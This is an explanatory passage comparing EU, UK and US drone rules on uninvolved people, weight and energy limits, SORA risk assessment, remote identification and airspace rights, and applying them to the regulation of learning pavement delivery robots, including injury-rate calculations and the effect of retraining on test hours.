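A person becomes involved only if, before the flight, she gives explicit consent, which can be spoken, and receives clear instructions on what to do if the drone behaves unexpectedly. She should broadly understand the risk, and the operator should ask her simple questions to check that she has understood. The organisers can't exclude her from the event if she refuses. An announcement at a music festival, a line on the ticket or a text message isn't enough. By this standard, a sign on a pavement robot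 wouldn't be enough to make passers-by involved either.

To count as involved, a person must also be able to react to the drone. According to EASA's *Who is an 'uninvolved person'?* (2020), people don't count as involved if they are too busy working or watching something else to follow the drone and get out of its way. This goes further than informed consent, which concerns a person's choice rather than her attention. By this standard, a nurse who had agreed to work near a learning robot would be uninvolved while changing a dressing, and so would a dinner guest busy eating. EASA also counts a driver as uninvolved when a drone flies over her car, because the distraction alone could cause a crash.

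Britain defines taking part more narrowly than the EU does. The UK CAA's *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions* counts only the operator and people acting for the operator, such as the pilot and ground crew, so a spectator who agrees to let a drone fly over her apparently remains uninvolved. Similarly, Section 107.39 of the US federal drone rules lets a pilot fly over people who are "directly participating" in the operation, which under official guidance means the crew and others needed for a safe flight. These definitions give a willing volunteer less say than the EU's does, but they remove the operator's incentive to press people for consent.

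### Distances and crowds

The EU's "open" category covers lower-risk drone flights that need no prior authorisation. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg and stay within 120 metres of the ground, normally in the pilot's sight. *UAS Operations in the Open and Specific Categories* (2020) gives the detailed limits, which tighten as drones get heavier.

| Drone | Limit near uninvolved people |
|---|---|
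| Under 250 g | May fly over them |
| Generally under 900 g (class C1) | The pilot must reasonably expect not to fly over them, and must keep any accidental overflight short |
| Under 4 kg (class C2) | No overflight; 30 metres away horizontally, or 5 metres in low-speed mode |
| Other drones under 25 kg | Nobody uninvolved in danger, and 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas |

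No drone in the open category may fly over an *assembly of people*, which is a crowd too dense for the people in it to move away. The regulators considered defining an assembly by the number of people, but the suggested numbers varied widely, so they based the definition on whether people can move away. EASA's examples include shopping streets during opening hours.

That test would suit pavements well. A wheelchair user between a wall and a parked van can't get out of a robot's way, even if nobody else is there. A robot rule based on the same idea would require more caution around her than around ten people in an open square.

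An operator who wants to exceed these limits needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The authority decides without asking the people underneath. Drone law therefore identifies people who haven't agreed, but it doesn't give them a right to refuse.

### US categories for flight over people

The United States allows small drones to fly over people who aren't participating if the drone fits one of four categories:

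- Category 1 drones weigh 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less, including everything attached, and have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 107.110 Category 1 operations* (2024) sets no energy limit.
- Category 2 drones must not cause an injury as severe as a rigid object would by transferring 11 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, or about 15 joules. The rule, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also bans exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.
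- Category 3 drones have a higher threshold of 25 foot-pounds, or about 34 joules, under eCFR's *§ 107.130 Category 3 operations*. They may not fly over open-air assemblies. Elsewhere, they can only pass over people briefly, unless the site is closed or restricted and everyone there knows that a drone may fly over.
- Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate, and the pilot must follow the operating limits that the FAA specifies for the aircraft, as eCFR's *§ 107.140 Category 4 operations* requires.

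On a closed site, US law accepts notice where EU rules would require each person's explicit consent. Notice is more meaningful at such a site than on a pavement, because people who object can usually stay away.

### Comparing a drone with a pavement robot

A 30 kg robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 30 × 1.5² = 33.75 joules, almost exactly the Category 3 figure. A 1 kg drone reaches the same energy by falling three and a half metres. This match doesn't show that the robot is about as safe as a legal drone.

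The US thresholds are based on how badly a person is hurt rather than how much energy the drone carries. A plastic drone that crumples or glances off may transfer only part of its energy. If a robot carrying 34 joules hits a standing 70 kg adult and then moves along with her, about 7 joules go into her motion and about 24 into deforming its bumper and her leg. If she is against a wall, nearly all 34 go into deformation, and the motors may keep pushing.

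The place and area of contact matter too. A falling drone is likely to hit someone's head or shoulders, while a low robot usually hits the legs. A padded bumper spreads the force over a larger area than a metal corner does. If a wheel rolls over someone's foot, the robot's weight matters more than its speed. The robot may also knock a person down. If a 70 kg adult's centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 480 joules, 14 times the robot's energy.

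Even for drones, energy alone is a poor guide. A 250-gram drone flying at 25 metres per second has 78 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice as much as the robot, yet it can qualify for Category 1. Robot regulators could also use an injury threshold, but they would need tests that cover injuries to legs, feet and children's bodies, as well as the existing contact limits for industrial robots.

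### The European risk assessment

For flights outside the open category, European operators can use the *specific operations risk assessment* (SORA). EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 and kept version 2.0 in force (*ED Decision 2025/018/R*, 2025). SORA's aim is to keep deaths among uninvolved people on the ground below one per million flight hours, a rate based on the risk from crewed aircraft.

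EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) says that involved persons should give informed consent to the risk. For everyone else, the safety target takes the place of consent.

The operator works through ten steps:

1. Describe the flight, the area and the drone.
2. Find the ground risk class, from 1 to 10, using the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density below.
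3. Subtract points for measures that put fewer people at risk or soften an impact. One point usually represents about a tenfold reduction in risk.
4. Classify the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft.
5. Reduce that risk by choosing the time or place of the flight.
6. Plan how the drone will detect and avoid any aircraft that remain.
7. Combine the ground and air risks into an assurance level from I to VI.
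8. Show that the drone will stay inside its planned area.
9. Meet up to 17 safety objectives, covering matters such as design, maintenance and crew training, with stricter proof at higher levels.
10. Submit all the evidence to the authority.

A delivery drone two metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres per second, has a ground risk class of 6 when it flies over a suburb of 4,000 people per square kilometre. The operator may subtract one point because most residents are indoors and another for a well-tested parachute, which leaves 4. If crewed aircraft are rare there, the assurance level is III, and the authority can accept the designer's own statement that the design meets the requirements. Without those two deductions, the level would be V, and the drone would need a type certificate from EASA.

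Over a crowded shopping street, the same drone would start at class 8. The operator couldn't subtract a point for shelter because the people are outdoors. If the final class were still above 7, the method wouldn't apply and the flight would need full certification.

### A learning robot in a shopping street

Suppose a 30 kg robot learns to deliver parcels on a shopping street 400 metres long and 10 metres wide. At noon, 250 people are on the street, one for every 16 square metres. The street is busy but not packed, yet its density of 62,500 people per square kilometre falls in SORA's highest band.

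Density matters less for a robot than for a falling drone, because the robot seeks out a path between people and meets them one after another. Injuries are also a better measure than deaths. SORA counts deaths partly because authorities rarely miss one, but a pavement robot could hurt many people without killing anybody. An adapted method could use this formula:

injuries per hour = L × c × j

Here L is the number of failures per hour, c is the chance that a failure leads to contact with a person, and j is the chance that the contact causes an injury needing treatment. Suppose the authority allows one such injury per 100,000 hours, c is 20% and j is 5%. The robot may then fail at most once every 1,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, by the same statistics that apply to cars. Ten identical robots working ten hours a day would complete those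 hours in a month. EASA also requires 3,000 test hours when a designer relies on flight tests to support assurance level III.

If the robots worked only before the shops opened, with a tenth as many people around, c might fall to 2%. One failure per 100 hours would then be tolerable, and three days of testing could be enough. Padding would similarly reduce j.

Like a limit per trip, this allowance doesn't cap the total number of injuries. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 3,000 hours a year, could injure 30 people a year and stay within it. SORA's target doesn't cap the total either, because it is also a rate per hour.

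The developer would also have to define what counts as a failure. In SORA, an operation is out of control when its outcome "highly relies on providence". A robot that cuts in front of a pedestrian and depends on her stopping to avoid a collision arguably fits that description.

### When training changes the failure rate

The calculation assumes that L is constant, which is reasonable for a fixed design. EASA lets an operator rely on a designer's test hours only if the designer confirms that any differences in configuration don't undermine the results. The UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methoology* says that if a loss of control leads to a design change, some or all of the tests may have to start again.

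Frequent updates therefore cause the same problem here as in road tests. If ten robots receive a new policy every week, each version accumulates only 700 hours, so none reaches 3,000.

Combining the hours from before and after an update would again hide a dangerous change. Suppose the robots complete 3,000 hours without a failure, and then an update raises the failure rate to one per 100 hours. After another 100 hours and one failure, the combined record is one failure in 3,100 hours. That rate is about a third of the limit, even though the policy now on the street fails at ten times the limit.

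Training can also change c. If the robot learns to pass closer to people, a failure that used to be harmless may now end in contact. If c rose from 20% to 60%, injuries would triple even if the robot failed no more often than before.

The UK guidance also warns that hours of operation aren't an accurate test of some systems, including some software, and that these systems need other kinds of analysis. Such analysis is still difficult for neural networks.

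EASA's drone rule *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions* requires an updated authorisation for significant changes, including changes in operations that affect the assumptions of the risk assessment. Applied strictly to learning robots, that could cover almost every retrained policy. An authority could avoid weekly applications by approving fixed limits on speed, weight, padding and area, and relying only on protections that training can't alter. If it assumed that an exploring policy fails once an hour, c × j would have to be no more than 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than at noon in the shopping street. A fenced site with only involved people inside would meet that requirement for bystanders. A slow, padded robot on a nearly empty street might also meet it, but its developer would have to demonstrate that.

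### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Most delivery drones fly where their pilots can't see them. In the United States, such flights have required case-by-case permission, and only seven drone operators hold the FAA's air carrier certificates, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). Part 108, a rule proposed in August 2025, would create a routine path to approval. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* lists package delivery and flight testing among the uses the rule would cover.

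The final rule entered White House review on 10 July 2026 and was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). One disputed provision of the proposal would sometimes require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to yield to a drone, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The equivalent on a pavement would be a rule that pedestrians keep their priority only if they carry a transmitter, which would make the robot's job easier by giving bystanders a new duty.

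Amazon began drone deliveries in College Station, Texas, in December 2022. Residents near the launch site complained mainly about noise, and some worried about their privacy and home values. Injuries played little part in the dispute. The city measured the drones at 47 to 61 decibels, roughly between the noise levels of a quiet office and a conversation.

In 2024 Amazon asked to increase its flights from 200 to 469 a day. Over a 15-hour day, that would mean a take-off or landing about once a minute. The mayor wrote to the FAA to oppose the increase, and in 2025 Amazon ended the service there. The trial would look like a success if measured only by deaths per flight hour. Residents could comment on the plan but had no right to stop it.

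Physical risk hasn't disappeared. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Arizona, one after the other.

### Remote identification and low-level airspace

A person who objects to a drone first has to find out whose it is. *Remote identification* is a radio signal that works like a number plate. In the United States, most drones that need registration must broadcast an identifier, their position, height and speed, and usually the position of the control station. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app may be able to receive the signal, but only the authorities can match the identifier to an owner. Even the smallest drones need remote identification for sustained flight over an open-air assembly.

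Pavement robots could broadcast an identifier too, along with their policy version and whether they are exploring. A blind pedestrian's phone could then warn her of an approaching robot. The signal wouldn't help people without a phone, and it wouldn't reveal what the company does with the robot's video.

Knowing who owns a drone doesn't settle whether it may fly there. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), military aircraft flew as low as 83 feet over a chicken farm, and about 150 chickens died after flying into walls in fright. The Supreme Court rejected the old idea that landowners own the sky without limit, but held that they own at least as much of the space above their land as they can occupy or use, and that low, frequent flights could amount to taking property. The Court didn't set a precise height, so how the ruling applies to delivery drones remains unsettled.

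In Nevada, with some exceptions, a landowner can sue over a drone flight below 250 feet if the drone has flown over the property before and the landowner has told its owner to stay away. This lets landowners enforce a refusal without requiring operators to get consent before first flying over a property. A similar rule could help someone whose garden a delivery robot keeps crossing, but not a pedestrian on a public pavement.

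Uncertainty about these rights can be dangerous. In June 2024 a Florida man shot at a Walmart delivery drone near his home because he believed it was watching him, and police arrested him. His attempt to protect his privacy put his neighbours at risk, because a stray bullet could have hit one of them.

### Noise and surveillance

Critics of drone law say that it deals better with falling objects than with noise or cameras, and they are largely right. SORA excludes privacy, data protection and environmental protection. On EASA's application form, the operator only has to declare that it will comply with the laws on these subjects. EASA's guidance also treats people under a roof as unaffected by most drones weighing less than 25 kg. The roof may protect them from a falling drone, but they can still be disturbed by noise or filmed through a window.

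English law has a similar imbalance. Under the Civil Aviation Act 1982, someone hit by an object falling from an aircraft can usually claim compensation without proving fault. But the same section bars trespass and nuisance claims based only on a flight that follows the rules and stays at a reasonable height. In *Bernstein v Skyviews* (1977), a landowner lost his case over a single aerial photograph of his house, though the judge suggested that constant aerial surveillance might be a nuisance.

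Regulators can reply that one assessment needn't cover everything, because data protection law already applies to a drone's camera and an aviation engineer isn't the best person to enforce it. National authorities may also consider privacy and "disruption of a community" when they decide on an application. That defence is fair when authorities do consider these things, but they can also ignore disruption, and SORA provides no way to measure it.

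The gap would matter more for pavement robots, because they probably delay and obstruct people much more often than they seriously injure them. Limits on how many robots may use a street and where they may wait would address some of the delay and obstruction, and would still apply when a robot's policy changed.
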